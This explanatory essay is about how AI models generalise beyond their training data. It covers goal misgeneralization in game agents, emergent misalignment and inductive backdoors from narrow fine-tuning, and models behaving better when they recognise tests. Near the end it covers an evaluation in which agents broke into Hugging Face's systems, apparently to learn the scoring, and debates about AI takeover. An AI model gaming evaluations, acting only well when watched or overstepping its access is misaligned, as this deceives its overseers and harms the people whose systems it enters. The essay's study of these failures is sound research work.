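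Language models' scores on unfamiliar games rose enough in the six months after March to show that the models could handle such games, but the reason for the rise is less clear. The models may have become better at situations unlike their training data, or developers may have widened the training data until such games were no longer unfamiliar. The games used for scoring are not public, so simple memorisation is unlikely. But a developer who knows the format can invent thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and there is no way to tell from a score whether anyone has done so. The companies could help settle this by disclosing their training data.

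The controlled experiments support both sides. The cyclone models failed without examples of strong tropical storms and partly recovered when given examples from another ocean. Adding a few examples of a missing combination fixed the letter models. In these cases, performance depended on whether the training data included similar examples. Li and Webb's models are the exception, because a larger vocabulary led them to learn a rule that worked on cases absent from the data. In practice, training on more kinds of games helps a model play those kinds, while a model that has learned how to explore any game can keep succeeding on new kinds as long as exploring works.

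Neither account fully explains the coding agents' results. The agents turned a task in an unfamiliar language into one in Python, for which they had plentiful training data. They also collected new data as they worked, since each trial run showed what a piece of code does. This is close to labelling a few examples from the new distribution, a step already recommended in the theory of learning under shift. An agent that explores a game also collects data in this way. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that external tools can solve problems that no practical change to a model's parameters could, such as exact arithmetic with long numbers. They call their formal version of this claim "tautological by design", but the increase from 29 to 79 Brainfuck problems solved is a good practical illustration.

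Such success depends on mistakes being harmless and easy to detect. A Brainfuck program can crash on a trial run without doing any harm, and the interpreter reports the crash. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast gets one forecast at a time and finds out only later whether it was right. These benchmarks also don't test for goal misgeneralization.

### Why better averages can hide the worst cases

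Broader data helped in nearly all of these experiments, so a model trained on more varied data will probably fail less often on unfamiliar inputs overall. But it may still be unreliable in the worst conditions it meets. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. Suppose a weather model's error is the same everywhere, and a change to the model doubles the error inside cyclones but reduces it by 1% elsewhere. The average error would still fall by about 0.5%.

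Testing the rare cases separately removes this problem but leaves few cases to test. Sun and colleagues had 20 Category 5 storms from six years. If a model forecast all 20 well, and the storms were independent draws from the same distribution, a true failure rate of up to 14% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Comparing one model with another measures only relative accuracy. FGN located most storms of 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble, but an emergency planner can't tell from this how often its error exceeds, say, 200 km.

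Adding the right data also requires knowing what is missing. The makers of WeatherNext Cyclones could use a cyclone database because forecasters had recorded cyclones for decades and already knew that global models predicted their intensity badly. Researchers discovered Pangu-Weather's difficulty with sudden turns when they sorted storms by the shape of their paths. Before that, the storms that turned suddenly were included in an average on which the model did better than its competitors.

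## Models that stay competent but do the wrong thing

In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills outside its training distribution but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. By contrast, a weather model that forecasts a Category 5 cyclone as a moderate storm lacks a skill. The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, from 2021 and 2022, used agents in simulated games, where experimenters could change one feature of the world and keep the rest the same.

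### The coin and the partner

In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game using reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

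The reward was correct, but going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The automatically generated training levels varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, but not in the position of the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably.

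A success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the agent's path. The trained agent may have gained the other 3.63 percentage points only by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

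Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training rewards were consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape, and its inductive bias favoured colour. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

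*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, built by another team for a different purpose, that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it, although no reward depended on following. In the test, a different bot visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

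In another test by the same team, the agent's view was turned upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This ordinary incompetence did little harm, because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero in this game. The agent scored so badly when it followed the wrong bot because it could still navigate well enough to keep up with it.

Shah and colleagues consider a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model could also have done the intended task in the new setting, for instance after a little extra training. Langosco and colleagues instead use a statistical test, in which an agent has misgeneralized if it gets low intended reward and its path is more probable under some reward-seeking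 policy than under an arbitrary one.

Experimenters designed most of these examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The examples do show that a model can learn to do the wrong thing even when its training feedback is correct. This is another case of underspecification, but here every behaviour that fits the training data is skilled.

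The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples. Each contained questions about the values of two unknowns, followed by the evaluation of an expression such as $j+o-6$. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when prompted to evaluate $6+2$, which has no unknowns, it would first output "What's 6?", matching the examples, which all had a question before the answer.

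### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It isn't strictly goal misgeneralization, because the fine-tuning data did contain bad behaviour, but it is relevant here because the change extended so far beyond that data.

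*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a public model, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers on other subjects rose from 0 to 40.7%, and a score for average alignment fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Honesty on a separate test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The fine-tuned model was then steered, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it ran. The pattern was one for honesty, taken from the original model. One version of this steering raised honesty to 79.4%, well above its level before fine-tuning, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned.

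*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the broad change to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which the paper associates with a persona, a character that the model can adopt. In its experiments, the harmful fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When the researchers removed those directions from the model's activity throughout the fine-tuning, the figure was 0.0%. When they removed an equal number of random directions instead, it was 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning made it broadly misaligned, and the more they added, the more misaligned it became. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something that the model had already learned, which would explain how a few narrow examples can change its behavior so broadly.

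The misbehaviour is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions bring it out much more than others, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how aligned its answer will be afterwards. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports on models fine-tuned on milder data, namely liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting shift weakened as questions moved further in meaning from politics, though it still affected a test of gender bias.

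*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a safety test given only after fine-tuning cannot separate new misbehaviour from what the model already did. It therefore measures the change from the original model, and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same kind. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that if every training example has the same system prompt or formatting, a model may learn to misbehave only when that pattern is present. A test without the pattern would then make the training look safer than it is.

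Researchers don't yet know why narrow data has such broad effects. In their December 2025 follow-up, *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and others found that the effect isn't specific to bad behaviour. They report that models can extend many kinds of novel behaviour far beyond a very narrow training set, in ways that are hard to predict from the data. Filtering out suspicious examples may not prevent this.

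### Training that fits two behaviours

Some experiments train a model on data that fits two behaviours equally well, then test which one it shows on other inputs. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models, mostly a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, on prompts with a tag specifying English, all paired with English answers. A model could fit this data either by obeying the tag or by always answering in English. Before training, the model obeyed the tag whichever language it specified. Afterwards, it answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish, while keeping more than 90% of its score on a general knowledge exam.

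The outcome depended on details that seem minor. With the languages swapped, a model trained on Spanish still obeyed the tag when asked for English. The model also obeyed if the training tags varied between English, French and German, but not if they varied between English, British English and Scottish English. Training a model to mention plants on request made it mention plants even when asked for animals, but the same experiment with elephants and cats had no such effect. Adding a large amount of unrelated instruction-following data didn't prevent the failure.

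One informal explanation is that training favours whatever saves work. If every tag says English, the model doesn't need the part that reads tags, but if the tags name three different languages, it does. This explanation fits the language results but not the animal results, and the researchers came to doubt that any short theory covers all their cases.

If a model behaves well on everything its developers can train on but badly elsewhere, more training on good behaviour might remove the bad behaviour too, even though no training example covers it. In one experiment, a model trained on requests to solve maths problems correctly kept solving them correctly when told to make careless mistakes. Nobody can yet predict when this will happen.

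Training on some inputs can also make a model behave worse on others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme example to show what is possible. They used multiple-choice questions that began with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with no other difference between the two sets. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small public model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions marked A correctly and refuses those marked B, and Bob does the reverse. The resulting model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

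They then applied reinforcement learning to questions marked A only, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice. It could still answer the questions, since it answered the same ones correctly when they were marked A. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

A simplified calculation shows why. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training tasks. The mixture's average reward is $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$. If the weights come from adjustable parameters $\eta_i$ through the softmax function, then training to increase $\bar r$ changes the parameters at the rate

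$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Policies that earn more reward than average gain weight, and in the long run every policy that earns less than the best one disappears. The formula doesn't include what a policy does on other tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues also labelled questions with years and built a model from three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions moved it mostly to the 2025 policy, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions was necessarily zero throughout, because none of the three policies answers them and the training only chose between policies. In principle, a developer who keeps retraining on recent data could always be a year behind in this way. It is unknown whether anything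 similar happens in ordinary models. The labels are much more obvious than most real differences between training and use, and the experimenters built in the refusals themselves.

### Christiano's argument about machinery

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that a malign failure requires the model to use its intelligence to do something actively bad (quoted in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, an online discussion of the argument). Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a part of the model only through that part's effect on training examples, so a part that never does anything in training can't have become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that also runs during training, under conditions in which it happens to behave well.

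A more hopeful conjecture in the discussion, based on this, is that if a model with a correct training objective is too far from its training distribution to be aligned, it won't act intelligently there either. Unfamiliar situations would then produce clumsy failures but no skilled and harmful ones.

A model's machinery does at deployment what it did in training, but the result need not serve the same aim, as a reply in the discussion explains. The CoinRun agent reached the coin in training by running and jumping, and in the test the same behaviour took it past the coin. Another reply makes the point in terms of abstractions, the simplified concepts that a model's computation depends on. Good behaviour may depend on one set of abstractions and competence on another, and the first set may fail before the second.

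Christiano's own claim is narrower, and this objection does not refute it. It is also useful in practice, because if the machinery behind a future failure already runs on training data, people who inspect the model have a chance of finding it there. Machinery that stayed inactive throughout training would be like a hidden backdoor, which is very hard to find before anyone has seen its trigger. The work on emergent misalignment fits the claim fairly well, since the directions responsible for the bad behaviour were present before the fine-tuning. But inspection would still be difficult. Someone who looked inside the CoinRun agent during training would find useful machinery that avoids enemies and moves right, and would have to notice that the agent's route did not depend on the coin.

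### Does competence generalise further than alignment?

According to a 2026 argument that goes further than these replies, competence will usually outlast alignment. Almost any training task rewards a model for predicting and planning well, even if the designers made mistakes. A model trained on a maths problem with a buggy checker still learns something about reasoning, whether it solves the problem or finds a way round the checker. But the same mistakes can spoil training for good values, because they reward something other than what the designers intended. For example, if human graders prefer flattering answers, a model that flatters them gets the highest score.

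According to the argument, a model can also repair flaws in its own competence. A model might wrongly learn that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. When it uses a wrong logarithm to model a bridge, the results are inconsistent or the code fails, and a capable model can trace the error. But if a model learns to be kind and also to make people dependent on it, no calculation fails as a result. If it examines its own aims, it judges them by the aims it already has, so it has no particular reason to remove the one its developers didn't want.

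Testing this requires separating what a model can do from what it does. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called elicitation. They worked with reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Elicitation is a model's accuracy on a new kind of task after training on an old one, divided by the accuracy it can reach when trained on the new task. If these accuracies are 60% and 80%, elicitation is 75%, meaning the model uses three quarters of its ability on the new task.

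Their reward models appeared to generalise very well. One trained to judge Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. But the models often failed on instructions designed to distinguish following an instruction from sounding like a person on the internet. For example, if an instruction forbade answering in capitals but mentioned that doing so would earn $100, the models tended to favour the response that tried to earn the money. On 6 of the 15 hardest shifts, even the better training methods did about as well as random guessing or worse. This supports the argument, though the models are from 2023 and the researchers picked those 15 shifts for their difficulty.

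Other results limit the argument about competence, which models seem to recover only where the environment returns usable feedback and they have learned to use it. The cyclone models trained without strong storms did not extrapolate to such storms, and a single forecast provides no feedback that could have corrected the models. GPT-5.4 mastered Brainfuck only once it could run programs and see the errors. The agent that followed the wrong bot got feedback at every sphere but kept following the bot.

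Emergent misalignment complicates the argument in another way, because it shows that a change in a model's character can spread to almost any subject without being corrected or reinforced there. Most documented cases involve bad traits, but nothing in the proposed mechanism limits it to them. Whether today's models have acquired good traits this way is part of a larger dispute about what their good behaviour so far shows.

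The point about feedback still holds, because only people can penalise an unwanted aim, and they can do so only when they see the resulting behaviour and recognise it as wrong.

### How search magnifies a small error

The models discussed so far mostly produce one action at a time. Many systems also search by generating many options, scoring each one, and carrying out the one with the highest score. If some scores are slightly wrong, search tends to select options whose scores are too high.

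*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies such failures. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. In the variant called extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high score leads to unusual situations where the relation between score and goal no longer holds.

One cause is a score that is too simple. Suppose a farmer has tried fertiliser doses between 0 and 2 units, and the true gain from a dose $s$ is

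$$G(s)=s-0.01\,s^3.$$

In the range the farmer has tried, the cubic term is at most 0.08, so the simple score $M(s)=s$ fits well. A program that picks the highest-scoring dose between 0 and 12 will choose 12, where the score predicts a gain of 12. The true gain is $12-17.28=-5.28$, so the crop does worse than with no fertiliser. A dose picked at random from the same range would give an average gain of 1.68. The best dose is about 5.8, with a gain of about 3.8, but the program doesn't choose it because the score keeps rising up to 12.

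The relation between a measurement and what it is used to predict can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A formula that predicts storm damage from the gauge's readings may be correct for ordinary winds and fail above that limit.

Even rare errors become common under search. Suppose 1% of the plans a system generates are harmful but mistakenly score higher than any good plan. If the system carries out one plan at random, it does harm 1% of the time. If it generates $n$ independent plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it does harm whenever at least one is harmful, which has probability $1-0.99^n$. That is about 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100, and 99% for 500. The plans come from the same distribution in every case, so the increase in harm comes from the search. Testing the score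 on randomly chosen plans would show 99% accuracy no matter how many plans the system searches.

More search gives better results if the score's errors are small compared with the real differences between options, across all the options the search can reach. But a more capable system can usually reach more options, including ones that nobody considered when checking the score. Similarly, greater skill lets an agent with a misgeneralized goal reach situations in which its goal and the intended one differ more.

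### Training meant to carry good behaviour further

If narrow bad data can change a model broadly, good data might too. In 2026, Tice and colleagues tested this by training models on invented documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. Documents about bad behaviour made the models' choices worse, and documents about good behaviour seemed a promising remedy. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of the method in a pipeline closer to the company's production training.

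OpenAI made three versions of a model the size of its o4-mini that differed in midtraining, the stage between pretraining on general text and later training for particular skills. The first version trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI system faces a choice and does the right thing. The second trained on the same number of documents in which the AI system does the wrong thing, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that could mask the effect of the documents.

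On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the version with the good documents did best of the three and the version with the bad ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were a little less similar to the documents.

The effect did not extend to tests further from the training data. The versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of seven tests of conversation. The version with good documents did better on a test of blackmail, while the version with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations. Both usually did at least as well as the version without any such documents, so training on the subject may have mattered more than whether the AI in the story behaved well. On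 tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

Scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail improved during later reasoning training, which was unrelated to safety. This is some evidence against the idea that training for competence by itself erodes good behaviour. But the models may have become better at recognising tests, a possibility OpenAI did not rule out. OpenAI calls its findings early negative results for one kind of document. It suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that demonstrations of good conduct or an earlier stage of training might work better.

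A more direct proposal is to broaden alignment training to include the decisions that matter most. Developers would generate many scenarios in which a model could evade human control, gain a great deal of power or reconsider its own goals, and train it to decide well in them. They would also vary features that should make no difference to the decision, such as the setting, length and style of the conversation. The hope is that developers would no longer have to rely on good conduct in small tasks generalizing to situations that look nothing like them.

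The earlier experiments suggest that this can work if the training data varies in the right way. Training on thousands of different CoinRun levels did not help until the coin moved in a few of them. Training with three languages preserved obedience to the tag, but training with three names for English did not. The experimenters knew which feature would change in both cases, but developers of a general assistant don't, and Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant trained before the pandemic, when few people would have thought to vary whether there was one. It learned to book restaurant tables for its user's meetings with friends, and it keeps pushing restaurants when she asks for a video call.

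Models may also recognise that a scenario is invented. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan argued in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, apparently because its training had included similar tests. Such a model has learned something close to Alice's policy, but it responds to signs of a test instead of the label A. More realistic and varied scenarios would make that distinction harder to learn, but it is difficult to make scenarios about seizing power realistic for a model used mostly for routine tasks such as answering emails.

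## Judging unfamiliar behaviour by reflection and by extrapolation from familiar behaviour

Even an AI system trained on widely varied scenarios will eventually act in a situation that nobody planned for, and someone will have to judge its behaviour without a known correct answer. People can extrapolate, by checking whether the behaviour continues the pattern of what the system did in familiar cases. They can also reflect, by asking whether they would still approve of the behaviour after learning more, thinking carefully and comparing it with their other judgements.

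Reflection and extrapolation can give different answers. Suppose a hospital's software assistant has passed thousands of sensible prescriptions on to the pharmacy, and then a doctor mistakenly prescribes ten times the right dose. Passing this prescription on would fit the assistant's past behaviour, but nobody would approve of it on reflection. Most people would be glad if the assistant broke the pattern by holding the prescription back and phoning the ward.

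We could also describe the old pattern as "do what keeps patients safe", in which case withholding the prescription continues it. The familiar cases fit both descriptions, just as eight functions fitted the five labelled mushrooms. Extrapolation therefore depends on which description we choose, and the data don't determine that. Someone competent can choose between the descriptions by reflection.

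### Reflective equilibrium

The standard account of reflection in ethics is the method of reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in 1971. As Carl Knight explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts from considered judgements, which a person makes while reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that explain these judgements and extend them to other cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise either one. The person reaches equilibrium when the principles and judgements agree.

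For example, someone who condemns lying to customers and lying to friends might adopt the principle "never lie". Then they imagine a murderer asking where a friend is hiding. They are sure that lying would be right, so they weaken the principle. In another case they might keep the principle and stop telling white lies that used to seem harmless.

The narrow version of the method allows only small corrections to the starting judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and may give up any starting judgement. Knight calls the pure form impossibly demanding, and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it.

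A principle can apply to questions the person has not yet judged, such as Knight's example of the ethics of generative AI. The person can then form a new judgement, which may agree with the principle or count against it. So reflective equilibrium includes both extrapolating from a principle and checking the result against new judgements.

Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, worried that a principle might fit someone's judgements only by accident, so he wanted principles to have support from background theories that don't rest on the same judgements. The CoinRun agent learned a rule, "go right", that fitted every training level only by accident. Anyone who knows how platform games work has an independent reason to think that the goal is to reach the coin rather than the wall.

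Rawls's method lets people discard judgements they make with hesitation. This rule suits unfamiliar cases badly because nearly every judgement about them is hesitant, so the method would have the fewest judgements to work with where it is most needed. Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that low confidence is no reason to discard a judgement in advance, since reflection will probably reject a bad one anyway. Raz's more permissive rule seems better for unfamiliar cases.

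### The company director and the teddy bears

*Beyond the human training distribution*, an online essay, describes a case to which both tests can be applied. An AI system runs a company, and its developers trained it to maximise the share price, using examples of good and bad decisions by company directors and the price changes that followed. The essay assumes that the system doesn't do anything crude, such as hacking the stock ticker.

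Instead, the AI director has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. But the shareholders now own the only such bears. The bears are good listeners, bring their owners prestige, and make them more popular by managing their social media accounts well.

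Extrapolation gives two answers, depending on which pattern is extrapolated from the training examples. Suppose a shareholder loses $10,000 in shares and would not sell the bear for less than $30,000. If the pattern was "raise the share price", the plan is a disaster, because the price fell to zero. If the pattern was "make the shareholders better off", this shareholder has gained $20,000. The training examples fit both patterns, because in ordinary business shareholders gain when the share price rises. The essay treats this part of the case as unexpected but not morally difficult, since one can estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the loss.

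It is harder to judge whether anyone should make such bears at all. People have no settled view, so they compare it to keeping pets, using human tissue, or the relation of master to servant. The essayist felt uneasy and wanted to know whether the bears could suffer or have preferences. He thought the answers could lead him to either view, and he notes that the conclusion may also depend on which comparison comes to mind first.

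The plan has not passed the test of reflection, because "I need to think about this more" isn't approval, though nobody has shown that the plan is wrong. Nobody starts to reflect until the company is gone and the bears exist. An AI director that took reflection seriously would have described the plan to the shareholders before carrying it out.

According to the essay, a superintelligent system would face such questions constantly, because even a good plan has strange side effects. For example, the system's company might hire someone who spends the salary on making these bears. The system would have to decide whether avoiding that is worth the cost of hiring someone else. The essay concludes that such a system must learn to extrapolate moral values roughly as people do.

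### Keeping a model inside its scope

A commenter in an online discussion of deceptive alignment (when a model behaves well during training to protect a different aim) drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that nobody should ever knowingly use a model outside its training distribution. The commenter argued that developers should widen the range of situations a model covers only on purpose, with training data made specially by systems that are already aligned.

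Within the scope, the commenter wants the model to be in equilibrium with its episodes, the stretches of behaviour that it generates. A similar comment elsewhere sketches a procedure in which developers sample episodes, let each one run slightly further, retrain the model to predict the result, and repeat. If a model behaves badly in some episodes, its developers have either judged the episodes wrongly or built them badly. On this view, deceptive alignment is a failure of reflection because the model's episodes do not agree with its training target.

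Sampling a model's own behaviour is sensible because written principles often conflict or leave a case open, and only the responses the model generates show what it chooses. An audit that uses a fixed collection of other responses can miss those choices.

The rule is practical for a narrow system. Suppose a hospital wants to extend an X-ray model from adults to children. It could have radiologists label films of sixteen-year-olds, retrain and test the model, and then move on to fourteen-year-olds, so that each extrapolation is small and is checked before the next. Mistakes can still accumulate when one generation of models produces the data for the next. If each extension independently has a 2% chance of introducing an error that later ones preserve, the chance of at least one such error in 20 extensions is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%.

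Equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that the model has the right aim. Every episode from CoinRun's training levels would look fine, because the agent always gets the coin. The commenter adds that behaviour absent from the sampled episodes doesn't exist, but this is true only within the scope, and only if the samples cover that scope.

The rule is much harder to follow for a general assistant, because nobody can say exactly where its training distribution ends. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings, and that no reward function chosen or learned in advance can deal with all the resulting uncertainty. If he is right, a company that obeyed the rule strictly could not offer a general assistant. The word "knowingly" makes the rule easier to keep but also weaker, because a company can avoid knowingly breaking it by not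 checking for unfamiliar inputs.

### Teaching a model to generalise values

A 2026 proposal assumes that models will meet new situations and aims to make them handle these as people do, an ability it calls value generalisation. A person facing an unfamiliar case notices that it doesn't fit, chooses the concepts that matter, and weighs them to reach a verdict. The proposal is based partly on research by Gary Klein and others on how experienced people make sense of confusing situations.

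The proposal treats values separately from facts because failed predictions correct mistakes about facts but not about values. A model that predicts events may drop the concept "human" if it predicts better without it. If a model that acts for people drops the concept, no failed prediction will make it restore the concept. The aim is to build an explicit method of generalising values into a model's goals from the start. Even just noticing that a case is new would be useful, because the system could then stop or ask a person.

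The author claims that current language models are good at weighing concepts and can explain how different ethical theories would treat a case, including the downsides of each answer. He thinks they are bad at noticing that a case is unusual and at choosing the right concepts for it.

His test is based on a story about Plato, who supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken in reply. The author told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that the objector was holding a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human and suggested using a chicken instead, without considering that the fellow might be a chicken.

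A commenter replied that the people who watched Diogenes could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words. The commenter estimated that a five-token phrase carries about 83 bits of information, while a look at the scene gives far more than 17,000. The author answered that an accurate description would solve this case, but that describing a scene correctly is an unsolved problem in novel situations. He also granted that people who knew only those features would probably call the chicken human. The test therefore shows that a verdict depends on the description, but it is weak evidence that models are worse than people at noticing what is missing.

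Another commenter thought that language models generalise worse than people, but not by as much as critics tend to think. The coding agents that taught themselves to write Brainfuck are evidence for this, at least for tasks where a model can experiment.

The author argues that a good theory of generalisation would let developers check that the resulting system acts on good values, by testing, and partly proving, that it generalises human values at least as well as any person would. No such theory exists yet, and he has not published all the details of his plan. He also concedes that the research is dangerous, because a method for generalising values would probably make models more capable too. He would rather try the method early, on weaker models, than add it to powerful ones later.

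### Is good behaviour so far evidence?

Most people who feel reassured by today's AI models are extrapolating. The models mostly behave well, including in conversations their developers never foresaw, so perhaps later models will too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this inference in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, reconstructed their argument in a talk in December 2025. In his version, current methods give a system a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training. Those drives would be best satisfied by a world that people would consider nearly worthless. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so building one with anything like current methods would end in disaster.

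Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it gave them a liking for sex and high-calorie food. Contraception and ice cream later let people satisfy those likings without leaving more descendants. The likings had always been different from a desire for descendants, and nobody had been hiding this, but the difference became visible only when people had new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to be in radically new situations all the time, because it would have so many more options.

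In an essay he wrote before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith objects that people worried about alignment often count only the bad surprises. They took Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, so he argues that they must also count the many chatbots that behave normally in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that models misbehave in 40% of new situations if alignment is hard, and in 10% if it is easy. One case of misbehaviour multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by $40/10=4$. One case of good behaviour multiplies them by $60/90=2/3$. It therefore takes between three and four good cases to offset one bad one.

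The calculation changes the odds only when the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. If alignment is hard because models will misbehave once they can get away with it, both hypotheses predict good behaviour now, so the factor is 1 and a million polite conversations leave the odds unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept Carlsmith's point about evidence and still learn little from today's chatbots, but then they can't treat Sydney as strong evidence for their view.

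Carlsmith also doubts the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not make people want "inclusive genetic fitness", because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn early on, from human text, what people mean by honesty and harmlessness. Training can then reinforce those concepts, although he acknowledges that a model can learn a concept without adopting it as a goal.

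He also pointed out that nobody had yet caught a model reasoning that its ideal world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore take over. The misbehaviour he knew of mostly served aims that people can recognise, such as completing the task, though he added that this could change quickly. Later events showed that serious harm doesn't require alien aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. That apparent motive fits Carlsmith's description of the aims better than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but by Carlsmith's own rule the break-in also counts against the view that alignment has been easy so far.

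### How much error is tolerable

Carlsmith accepts that models may well have alien drives but denies that disaster follows. An AI system's values would need to be almost exactly right if it were to optimise the whole future without correction. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

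He imagines two AI systems, one of which cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If the honest system is safe partly because it refuses to lie, the schmonest one may be safe too, as long as the two concepts agree in the cases it meets. People also have slightly different concepts of honesty, and people still trust each other in new situations.

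A system's tolerance for small errors in a concept depends on how it uses the concept. Carlsmith compares recognising cats in new photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough for recognition, but searching for the most cat-like image is riskier because the search magnifies small errors. He expects a refusal to lie to work more like recognition, because the system would rule out actions that count as lies and choose among the rest on other grounds.

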